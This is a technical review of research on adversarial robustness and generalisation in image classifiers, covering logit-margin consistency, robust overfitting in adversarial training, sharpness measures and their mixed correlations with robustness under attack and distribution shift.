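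A threshold on the logit margin can separate vulnerable inputs from robust ones at every attack size only if logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances to the boundary. Suppose input A is closer to the boundary than input B but has the larger logit margin. If the attack size is between their two distances, A is vulnerable and B is not, but any threshold that flags A as vulnerable also flags B.

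They used Kendall's tau to measure the agreement, computing it over pairs of images within one model rather than pairs of models. They tested 32 adversarially trained models on all 10,000 test images and measured the length of an attack as its largest change to any colour value. The last column shows how many robust images a threshold wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the images vulnerable to attacks of 8/255.

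| Models | Number | Kendall's tau | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, excluding two exceptions | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10 model DI0 | 1 | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 model XU80 | 1 | 0.43 | 83% |

A tau of 0.85 means that the logit margin orders about 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for DI0. The pattern also held for five ImageNet models (tau from 0.63 to 0.78) and for ten CIFAR-10 models trained to be robust to changes of limited Euclidean length (tau from 0.66 to 0.80). Consistency was unrelated to a model's robust accuracy.

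Both exceptions are WideResNets trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Using the exact feature margin instead of the logit margin raised tau only to 0.32 for DI0 and 0.45 for XU80. The mismatch must therefore arise mostly before the last layer, in the layers that turn inputs into features.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that a model is consistent when its earlier layers preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. A limit on how fast the features can change keeps inputs close to the boundary from having large logit margins, but it isn't enough because distant inputs can still have small ones.

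The features of the two exceptions still contained information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict input margins from the features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated by attack. Its predictions raised tau to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80. The share of robust images wrongly flagged fell to 51% for DI0 and 33% for XU80.

Margin consistency compares inputs within one model and doesn't make logit margins comparable between models. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0, so an image with a logit margin of 5 would be flagged as vulnerable in one model but not in another.

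The method is also of little use for ordinary networks, because nearly all their inputs are vulnerable. It hasn't been tested against attackers who deliberately aim for a large logit margin. Very long training could weaken it by pulling all the features of a class towards a single point, which would erase the differences in distance.

### Margins and the number of weights

A network may need many weights to fit its training data and still keep a wide margin. Von Berg and colleagues study class stability, which is the average input margin over the data distribution. Their theorem concerns classifiers that do better on the training data than any classifier of the same kind can do on new data, and so have partly memorised noise in the labels. For n training examples with d coordinates each and a classifier with p weights, the theorem limits the average margin to roughly

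√(p/(nd))

times a constant that depends on the data and on how much noise the classifier has memorised. A second term in the bound matters less when d is large.

The proof assumes that the data are isoperimetric, meaning that any quantity that varies slowly with the input has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Gaussian data have this property. The signed distance to a decision boundary varies slowly, since moving an input changes its signed distance by at most the distance moved. A classifier with a wide average margin therefore can't easily match random labels. Finding one that does requires searching a very large set of classifiers, and a set that large requires many weights.

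If a model has only as many weights as there are training examples (n), the limit shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in each example. Keeping the limit from shrinking requires about nd weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so nd is about 154 million. This is only a rough guide to scaling, because the constant in the theorem is unspecified and real images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

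The basic theorem covers finite sets of classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues extend it to networks with continuous weights by replacing the average input margin with the average of the certified bound m/L, where m is the logit margin and L is the steepest slope of the network.

The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer, trained until they fitted at least 99% of the training data. Average margin increased with width and levelled off at the largest sizes. It correlated with test accuracy, while the usual measures of weight size did not. These networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but convolutional networks showed the same trend in average margin.

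The theorem's condition is necessary, but meeting it doesn't ensure a wide margin. The WideResNet-70-16 that Paiton and colleagues tested has about 267 million weights, more than ten times as many as their ResNet-50. With ordinary training, its boundaries were about as close to the images as the smaller network's.

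## Ranking image classifiers by adversarial robustness

Ordinary training leaves decision boundaries so close to images that even small attacks usually succeed. Studies that rank classifiers by adversarial robustness therefore focus on networks trained to resist attacks. The two main studies appear to contradict each other. Flatter networks were clearly more robust in one, but in the other, most sharpness measures poorly predicted how well robustness carried over to new images.

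### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at every update. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add a small random change to each image.
2. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Trim the total change so that no value has moved by more than a limit ε, usually 8/255.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically seven to ten times.
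5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

In symbols, training looks for weights w that minimise the average over examples of

max ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y), taken over all changes δ within the limit ε

This quantity is the robust loss. The attack only approximates the maximum, so the measured robust loss is a lower bound on the true value.

Networks trained on ordinary images usually keep improving on test data long after they have fitted the training data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks instead show what they called robust overfitting. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, robust error on test images reaches its lowest point and then climbs, while robust loss on training images keeps falling.

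| Dataset | Attack limit | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Much of the field's apparent progress over plain adversarial training also disappeared when that training was stopped early. TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues matched that figure with plain adversarial training by stopping at the best point, and when they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. They chose the best point using the test images, so the early-stopped figures are slightly optimistic.

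*PRBench* (2025) still describes adversarial training as prone to significant overfitting, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the robust generalisation gap as a separate score alongside robust accuracy.

### Sharpness of the robust loss

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele asked whether flatness explains which networks avoid robust overfitting. They measured the flatness of the robust loss rather than the ordinary loss, because a network whose loss is flat on clean images can still fail under attack.

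Measuring the robust loss surface requires a new attack for every change to the weights, because an image altered to fool the original network is rarely the worst case for the changed network. Two earlier studies reused one fixed set of attacked images and found no link between flatness and robustness. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, attributed this result to the reuse of images, which severely underestimates the robust loss away from the original weights.

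Stutz and colleagues defined average-case sharpness as

mean over ν of [robust loss at w + ν] − robust loss at w

where ν is a random weight change. Within each layer, ν can be at most ξ times as long as that layer's weights, so rescaling the layers has no effect on the result. They set ξ to 0.5 and averaged over ten random changes. For worst-case sharpness, they searched for the most harmful weight change and the most harmful image changes together, with ξ at only 0.00075. The largest Hessian eigenvalue has no such protection against rescaling. It was 1,990 for their basic network, and rescaling the weights moved it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

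They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, with several variants of it, and with general remedies for overfitting such as weight decay and noisy labels. Most ran to the end without early stopping. Here are six of the 19 they list:

| Training | Robust test error | Robust training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
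| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks wide valleys | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the models, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss (rank correlation 0.87). Worst-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.54, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue didn't correlate with robustness.

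The relationship is weaker for robust error, which matters more to someone choosing a model. Among the 19 listed models, Kendall's tau between average-case sharpness and robust test error is about 0.49, so roughly three in four pairs of models are in the expected order. Part of the difference comes from the network's confidence in wrong answers. During robust overfitting, test loss can reach about 4, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability would produce only 2.3. Making the network less confident lowers the loss without correcting any answers. Label smoothing, for example, cut average-case sharpness from 1.21 to 0.65 but reduced robust error by just 1.6 percentage points.

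Much of the difference in robustness that sharpness predicted came from overfitting. The most robust group of models, with robust errors below 57%, had an average sharpness of 0.40 and an average robust error of 54.3%. The least robust group, with robust errors above 60%, averaged 1.21 and 61.0%. With early stopping, the same two groups had average robust errors of 53.6% and 54.4%, so anyone who already stops training early would gain little from this ranking.

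Sharpness also rose within a single run as soon as overfitting began. The learning rate was cut tenfold at about the same time, and a lower rate lets training settle in sharper regions, so the cut may explain some of the rise. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, kept the learning rate η constant and used the full dataset at every step. The largest Hessian eigenvalue first rose, then oscillated downwards to well below 2/η, the level around which it hovers in ordinary training. They held the attacked images fixed while computing the Hessian, so their measure differs from that of Stutz and colleagues. Still, their result shows that long adversarial training doesn't always increase curvature.

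### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues varied eight training choices on CIFAR-10:

- architecture: ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets
- method: ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified images
- steps in the training attack: 1 or 10
- optimiser: SGD with or without adversarial weight perturbation
- batch size: 32, 64, 128 or 256
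- data augmentation: yes or no
- extra data: yes or no
- early stopping: yes or no

They computed each measure on the training images and attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD. They mainly aimed to predict the robust generalisation gap, but an appendix repeats the analysis for robust accuracy on test images. The table gives Kendall's tau over all pairs of networks.

| Measure | Tau with the gap | Tau with robust test accuracy |
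|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | +0.79 | +0.60 |
| Loss on attacked images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Input-gradient norm on clean images | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Average-case sharpness of the robust loss | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Estimated sharpness of the clean loss | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Adaptive sharpness of the clean loss | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | +0.32 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, averaged over images. The input-gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. Estimated sharpness is the rise in loss after one step in the weight direction that most increases it.

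A positive tau in the first column means that networks with a higher value tend to have a larger gap, which is undesirable. In the second column, it means that they tend to be more robust. Average-case sharpness has a tau of −0.36 in the first column, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps, contrary to the flat-minimum argument. Estimated sharpness, at −0.07, ordered the networks barely better than chance.

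The second column also supports Stutz and colleagues' decision to use the robust loss. Networks with a sharper robust loss tended to be less robust, but those with a sharper clean loss tended to be more robust. Walter and colleagues saw the same reversal in their comparison of an adversarially trained ResNet with an ordinary one.

### Why a large training margin goes with a large gap

The gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. The strongest predictor of a large gap was a wide margin on attacked training images, mostly because of how the two quantities are defined. The probability margin on an attacked image is positive exactly when the network still classifies the image correctly, so the average margin closely tracks robust accuracy on the training data, which is the first term of the gap.

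Suppose two networks both classify 50% of attacked test images correctly, but one classifies 60% of attacked training images correctly and the other 100%. Their gaps between training and test accuracy are 10 and 50 points. The second network has the wider training margin and the larger gap, but both are equally robust on new images. In this collection, robust accuracy varied more on training data than on test data, so differences in the gap mostly reflect differences in training accuracy.

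Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. They found that robust test accuracy was highest when the average loss on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% to 61% for the correct class. Networks with lower loss had mostly memorised the attacked training images. But across the whole collection, a wider training margin correlated with higher robust test accuracy (+0.60), because networks with very narrow margins had never learned to resist attacks.

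The negative tau for the input gradient has a similar cause. As a network becomes confident about its training images, the slope of its loss at those images shrinks towards zero, so a small slope often indicates memorisation. This explains only part of the correlation, however. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks within the same narrow band of loss on attacked training images, the input gradient still had an average tau of −0.35 with the gap, the strongest of any measure. Estimated sharpness and average-case sharpness both had −0.12.

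Predicting the gap is also much easier than predicting robustness. Among networks that fitted the attacked training images reasonably well (a loss of 1.5 or less), regressions on the attacked loss and one other measure explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but only 4% to 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy. A developer could therefore estimate quite accurately how much robustness a network will lose on new images and still not know which network to choose.

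### Where the two studies disagree

In both studies, a sharper robust loss goes with lower robust accuracy, but the studies conflict on the gap. Among the 19 models that Stutz and colleagues list, tau between average-case sharpness and the gap is about +0.67, compared with −0.36 in the larger collection. The measure is the same, so the difference must come mostly from which networks each study compared or how it evaluated them.

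Stutz and colleagues list only adversarially trained networks. The larger collection includes 192 networks, one in seven, with ordinary training. Such networks usually fail on nearly all attacked images in both the training and test data, so the gap between their two error rates is close to zero.

A few such networks can reverse a trend, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Suppose three adversarially trained networks have sharpness values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 and gaps of 6, 41 and 52 points. All three pairs are in the expected order, so tau is 1. Now add two ordinary networks with sharpness values of 3 and 4 and gaps of zero. Each forms a pair in the wrong order with all three of the others, and the two tie with each other. Tau drops to (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3, although the trend among the first three networks is unchanged.

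Pooling robust and fragile networks explains part of the conflict. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a loss of 1.5 or less on attacked training images, tau for average-case sharpness weakened from −0.36 to −0.15. Among networks trained with the same number of attack steps, it averaged −0.10. Neither figure is positive, so pooling can't be the full explanation. Kim and colleagues also mixed three architectures and stopped half of their runs early. They measured sharpness on training images. Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images, but found that sharpness on training images also predicted robust test loss.

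One sharpness measure had a high correlation with the gap in the larger study (tau = +0.59), but Kim and colleagues attribute this to the split between robust and non-robust networks. The measure is the inverse of the largest random weight noise that raises error on attacked images by less than ten percentage points. If a network already fails on every attacked image, its error cannot rise, so it appears perfectly flat by this measure, and its gap is zero. Among the networks with low attacked loss, tau fell to 0.26.

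Simpson's paradox can also make a theory look correct. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) examined the networks from a contest on predicting test accuracy. Theory suggests that networks whose weight matrices have smaller spectral norms should do better. In one of the two tasks, this trend held across the pooled networks but reversed within the subgroups. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) found a similar reversal among 200 translation models after adding some trained at unusually high learning rates.

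### Holding training choices fixed

To examine the pooled figures more closely, Kim and colleagues used two conditional correlations. The first, ψ, comes from Jiang and colleagues and compares networks that differ in only one training choice. For batch size, ψ is the tau within each group of four networks that are identical except for batch size, averaged over all such groups. It shows whether a measure tracks the effect of changing the batch size.

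The second, π, holds one choice fixed and lets everything else vary. For the training method, π is the average of the tau values calculated separately for the networks trained with each method, such as TRADES. It shows whether a measure predicts robustness among networks trained with the same method.

Some of the variation between groups that led Kim and colleagues to add π is unavoidable. For the number of attack steps, each group contains only two networks, so tau can only be +1 or −1. Estimated sharpness had an average tau of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.98, which is what results when tau is +1 in about 60% of groups and −1 in the rest. The measure is inconsistent, but the large standard deviation gives no information beyond the average.

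Measures based on the size of the weights correlated more strongly with the gap when the architecture was fixed. For the logarithm of the product of all the layers' squared norms, tau was 0.18 across all networks and 0.37 among networks of the same architecture. This measure ranged from roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for one of the WideResNets, so in a pooled comparison it mostly reflects the architecture.

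Boundary thickness, the length of the stretch over which a network's preference between two classes fades, had a tau of −0.02 with the gap when all training methods were pooled. Among networks with plain adversarial training, however, thicker boundaries went strongly with smaller gaps, as Yang and colleagues had reported after comparing only networks trained that way. The pattern did not hold when TRADES and MART were included, probably because thickness depends on confidence and each method produces its own typical level of confidence. Kim and colleagues note that TRADES and plain adversarial training can give similar robustness with very different distributions of margins. Restricting the comparison to networks with a low attacked loss also restored the correlation, to −0.50.

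Kim and colleagues then tested over 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The networks include transformers and models trained on generated images. Probability margins, loss and the input gradient correlated consistently with the gap on all three datasets. They name no sharpness measure among the consistent predictors. RobustBench provides few details about how each network was trained, so they couldn't hold training choices fixed to the same extent.

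### Training for flatness

Correlations between flatness and robustness depend heavily on which networks are compared, so a more direct test is to make networks flatter and see whether they become more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes networks flatter by finding the small weight change that raises the loss most, computing the gradient at the changed weights, and applying that gradient to the original weights. This trains the network to keep its loss low throughout a small neighbourhood around its weights.

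Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with SAM on clean images only. These networks withstood attacks better than networks given standard training and lost no accuracy on clean images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same effect, which is plausible because input changes and weight changes are linked in a linear layer. Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training only when certain requirements apply, since the two methods make different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

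Adversarial weight perturbation applies the same idea to the robust loss. Wu and colleagues first attack the images in a batch, then find the weight change that most raises the loss on those attacked images. They limit each layer's change to a small fraction of the norm of its weights. They compute the update at the changed weights and then subtract the change. One search step is enough to find the weight change.

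In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation lowered robust test error from 62.8%, the figure for plain adversarial training, to 54.3%. It also raised robust *training* error from 10.7% to 43.1%, so it works largely by stopping the network from memorising attacked images. Early stopping does much the same. When both methods used it, robust test error was 54.6% for plain adversarial training and 53.6% for adversarial weight perturbation, so the gap shrank from 8.5 points to one.

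*Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) penalised the trace of the Hessian during adversarial training and also reports better robust accuracy, most clearly on ImageNet. Penalising sharpness therefore seems to help, but that doesn't make sharpness a good way to rank finished networks. Entropy-SGD produced a flatter network than adversarial weight perturbation did, both on average and in the worst case, but its robust error was 4.3 points higher. In Wu and colleagues' own comparison of five methods, the early-stopped network had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy. It did not have the highest robust accuracy, because it had reached only about 60% accuracy on the attacked training images. They concluded that flatness improves robustness on test data only if robustness on training data is already high.

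An intervention can also change several things at once. A training choice may shrink the gap by lowering a measure, or it may lower both independently. To distinguish these cases, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) groups networks that share two training settings and checks whether the measure is still informative about the gap within each group. This controls only for those two settings.

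Another problem, which Opazo found, is that penalties on simplified relative sharpness treat networks with identical predictions differently. Opazo also proved that adjusting the penalty's strength generally can't fix this when there are three or more classes. Adversarial weight perturbation is partly affected too, because adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights can increase their norm without changing the predictions, and the method then allows a larger perturbation.

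### Weight-curvature index and activation curvature

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combined the size of the weights with the curvature of the robust loss. Their index is

Σ √(‖Wₖ‖² tr(Hₖ))

summed over the layers k, where Wₖ holds the layer's weights and Hₖ is its part of the Hessian. Each term is the square root of that layer's relative sharpness.

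The formula comes from a bound on the robust generalisation gap for networks with noisy weights. Noise of variance σ² in a layer contributes ‖W‖²/(2λσ²) to one term of the bound, where λ is a constant, and up to σ² tr(H) to another. Choosing σ² to minimise the sum of these two expressions gives √(2/λ) times √(‖W‖² tr(H)). The index itself doesn't bound the gap, because Xu and Zhang left out a further term, arguing that it rises and falls with the second.

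They measured the index while training one ResNet-18 on each of three datasets. It rose and fell with the gap, particularly during robust overfitting. This shows that the index can follow the gap within a single run, but many quantities drift in one direction as a network overfits, and the main experiments don't test whether the index can rank different networks.

Xu and Zhang also used the index to control the learning rate, adjusting it after epoch 100 whenever the index exceeded a threshold. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% for the usual schedule. But their method's best robust accuracy during training was only 0.76 points higher than the usual schedule's best of 53.04%. Thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results, which suggests that the index's exact value matters little and that a fixed schedule might do as well. The index also fluctuates a lot,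 for reasons nobody understands yet, and the Hessian traces require a lot of computation.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. One of their functions is (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)), a smooth version of ReLU whose second derivative peaks at α/4, so a larger α gives a sharper bend. Robust accuracy was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, for two architectures, two datasets and three methods of adversarial training. With a peak of 7, a ResNet-18 reached up to 54.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.37% for ReLU.

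Yu and colleagues explain this by flatness: a measure based on the diagonal of the Hessian was also lowest when the peak was between 4 and 10. However, they measured this on networks with ordinary training, not on the adversarially trained networks whose robustness they reported. The two kinds of network can differ in sharpness in unexpected ways, so the link remains a conjecture. They also trained each adversarial configuration only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance.

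Results for individual activation functions also conflict. Yu and colleagues found that Swish was less robust than ReLU, at 48.08%. Stutz and colleagues found that SiLU, the same function as Swish, was more robust than ReLU even though its robust loss was sharper. The two studies used different training methods.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), a newer comparison of similar size, covers 1,152 networks with different architectures, optimisers and training settings. It proposes directional sharpness, which aggregates sharpness on small batches over several steps, and reports that this measure correlates much more strongly than adaptive or worst-case sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss without any attack. Directional sharpness would need a separate test on attacked images, because even the sign of a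 measure's correlation can differ between the robust generalisation gap and robust accuracy.

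## Image classifiers under noise, corruption and distribution shift

Fog, sensor noise or a change of photographer alters images in ways that don't depend on the classifier, unlike an adversarial attack. If the flat-minimum argument is right, flatter networks should lose less accuracy under these changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on several collections of trained models. In most collections, sharpness was either only weakly correlated with accuracy under distribution shift or higher in the more accurate models.

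### ImageNet models on unfamiliar pictures

One collection contains 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet from random starting weights. The runs differed in data augmentation, weight decay, the learning rate of a final training stage, and whether training randomly switched off parts of the network. Error on ordinary ImageNet test images ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.

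Another collection contains the original CLIP model and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, using a dataset much larger than ImageNet.

Besides the usual test set, Andriushchenko and colleagues used five others with the same kinds of object:

- ImageNet-V2: new photographs collected in the same way as the originals
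- ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions
- ImageNet-Sketch: drawings
- ImageNet-A: photographs selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong
- ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions and settings

The table gives Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error, so a positive value means flatter models made fewer errors. Sharpness is worst-case and adaptive, with each weight allowed to change by up to 0.2%.

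| Test images | 56 models from scratch | Same, logits normalised | 72 CLIP models | Same, logits normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.27 | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.27 | 0.09 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| ObjectNet | −0.45 | 0.03 | −0.51 | −0.47 |

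Among models trained from scratch, sharper models tended to make fewer errors, with or without distribution shift. Normalising the logits removed almost all of this correlation, so it probably came largely from differences in confidence.

One version of sharpness, average-case sharpness with normalised logits, did predict errors in this collection, with a tau of 0.29 to 0.46 across the six test sets. But in a similar collection of models that had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of images, tau for the same measure was between −0.25 and −0.06. The measures mostly separated models trained with parts of the network randomly switched off from those trained without this. Within each of these groups, models trained with more weight decay fairly consistently made fewer errors on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, but sharpness did not reflect this pattern.

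Comparing the two collections also goes against flatness. The models that started from ImageNet-21k made far fewer errors, yet their worst-case sharpness was higher.

### Why sharper CLIP models did better

In the CLIP collection, sharpness was only weakly related to error on ordinary ImageNet images, but flatter models had clearly higher error on most of the shifted test sets. On ImageNet-A, the sharper model had the lower error in 79% of pairs. Logit normalisation weakened the correlation on three of the four strongly shifted test sets but didn't remove it.

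The learning rate could explain the differences in robustness even if sharpness has no effect of its own. CLIP originally learned features from a very wide range of images, and these features also work on cartoons and odd photographs. Fine-tuning at a small learning rate changes them little, so the model keeps most of this ability. A large rate can overwrite them with features that suit ImageNet photographs but work less well on other kinds of images.

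A small learning rate lets training settle in sharper regions of the loss landscape, but it also leaves the model more accurate under distribution shift. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that CLIP models fine-tuned at higher learning rates tended to have lower sharpness but higher error on shifted images.

This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Every model had its own random mix of settings, so no clear groups of models shared only a learning rate. If the negative correlation survived within such groups, something besides the learning rate would have to be involved. The correlation also depends on how sharpness is measured. For average-case sharpness with normalised logits and the largest weight changes tested, tau was +0.26 on ImageNet-R and +0.23 on ImageNet-A.

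### Corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Some of the ImageNet models hadn't fitted their training data closely, which could distort worst-case sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided this problem with their CIFAR-10 networks, 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers, by keeping only those that had fitted the training data. They varied the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and the use of mixup and other augmentation. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C.

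On clean images, flatter ResNets made fewer errors than sharper ones trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings. This relationship disappeared across all the ResNets, where tau was 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. On corrupted images, the groups overlapped and the trend was even less clear, with overall tau values of 0.18 and −0.42. Sharpness could have helped someone choose among ResNets with similar training settings, at least for clean images, but it would have been a poor guide to which augmentation to use.

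The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups. The study measured sharpness in 48 ways by varying the definition and the size of the weight change. For 47 of these measures, sharper transformers tended to do better on corrupted images, with tau as low as −0.63, and the remaining measure gave a tau of 0.08.

For the ResNets, the sign of the correlation depended on how much each weight could change. When each weight could change by up to 0.1%, worst-case adaptive sharpness without normalisation had a tau of −0.42 with error on corrupted images. Tau rose to −0.10 at 0.2%, +0.20 at 0.4% and +0.24 at 0.8%.

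### Fifty BERT models trained alike

Andriushchenko and colleagues also examined 50 copies of Google's language model BERT, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All the copies had the same learning rate, so it can't explain any differences between them.

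All 50 models did about equally well on ordinary MNLI questions, but not on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. One part of HANS checks whether a model assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". The models' error rates on this part ranged from about 45% to 95%.

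Sharpness didn't help identify the better copies. When worst-case sharpness was measured with the smallest weight changes, its correlation with error was at most 0.04 on MNLI and each of the three parts of HANS, and most of the correlations were slightly negative.

Average-case sharpness gave larger tau values, from −0.58 to +0.24. If sharpness and error were unrelated, tau for 50 models would usually fall within about 0.2 of zero, so −0.58 is unlikely to be chance. That value comes from the word-overlap questions, where sharper copies tended to make fewer errors. Normalising the logits only changed it to −0.48, so their scale can't be the whole explanation either. On another part of HANS, average-case sharpness had a weak positive correlation with error. The study doesn't explain why the direction changed.

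### Regularisers that make networks sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, made a more controlled comparison by changing only the regularisers, which are additions to training meant to improve performance on new data. They tested weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. For each of ten random seeds, every version of a network began with the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

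They also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so lower is better. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with relative sharpness in its exact form.

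| Training | Relative sharpness | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 35 | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.186 |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.174 |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.108 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 89 | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.096 |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6% | 68.8% | 0.077 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8% | 71.4% | 0.014 |

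Every regulariser made the network sharper, including SAM, which is designed to make it flatter. The sharpest network was also the most accurate on corrupted images and the best calibrated. Weight decay on its own nearly doubled sharpness without improving accuracy on corrupted images, so greater sharpness alone doesn't make a network more robust.

Calibration and robustness do not always improve together. On CIFAR-100, weight decay cut the calibration error from 0.220 to 0.099, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 38.8% to 37.9%.

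Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In one demonstration, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum can therefore result from a task that leaves little room for the decision boundary, even without overfitting.

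Confidence could explain much of the CIFAR-10 result too. The unregularised networks reached a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99% for the correct class. At that confidence, last-layer curvature almost vanishes. Augmentation keeps changing the training images, which probably keeps the network's confidence on them lower. This would raise its measured sharpness and reduce its overconfidence on test images. The original training images gave almost the same relative sharpness, so the sharpness wasn't an artefact of measuring it on altered images.

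### The same networks at other learning rates

The trend in the table reverses when the learning rate and batch size change instead of the regulariser. Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment at two learning rates and two batch sizes:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Relative sharpness, no regulariser | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative sharpness, augmentation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
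|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 256 | 34.6 | 58.6% | 2,903 | 68.8% |
| 0.001 | 128 | 27.9 | 63.0% | 3,735 | 71.5% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 16.6 | 70.8% | 1,605 | 72.9% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 8.8 | 72.0% | 2,865 | 72.6% |

Without a regulariser, the flatter networks were more robust in all six pairs of settings. Yet adding augmentation made the network both sharper and more robust in every row, which makes this another case of Simpson's paradox.

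The gain from augmentation also shrinks as the starting network improves. In the first row, sharpness rises 84-fold and accuracy on corrupted images rises by 10.1 percentage points. In the last row, sharpness rises 326-fold but accuracy rises by only 0.6 points. The size of a change in sharpness is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the change in robustness.

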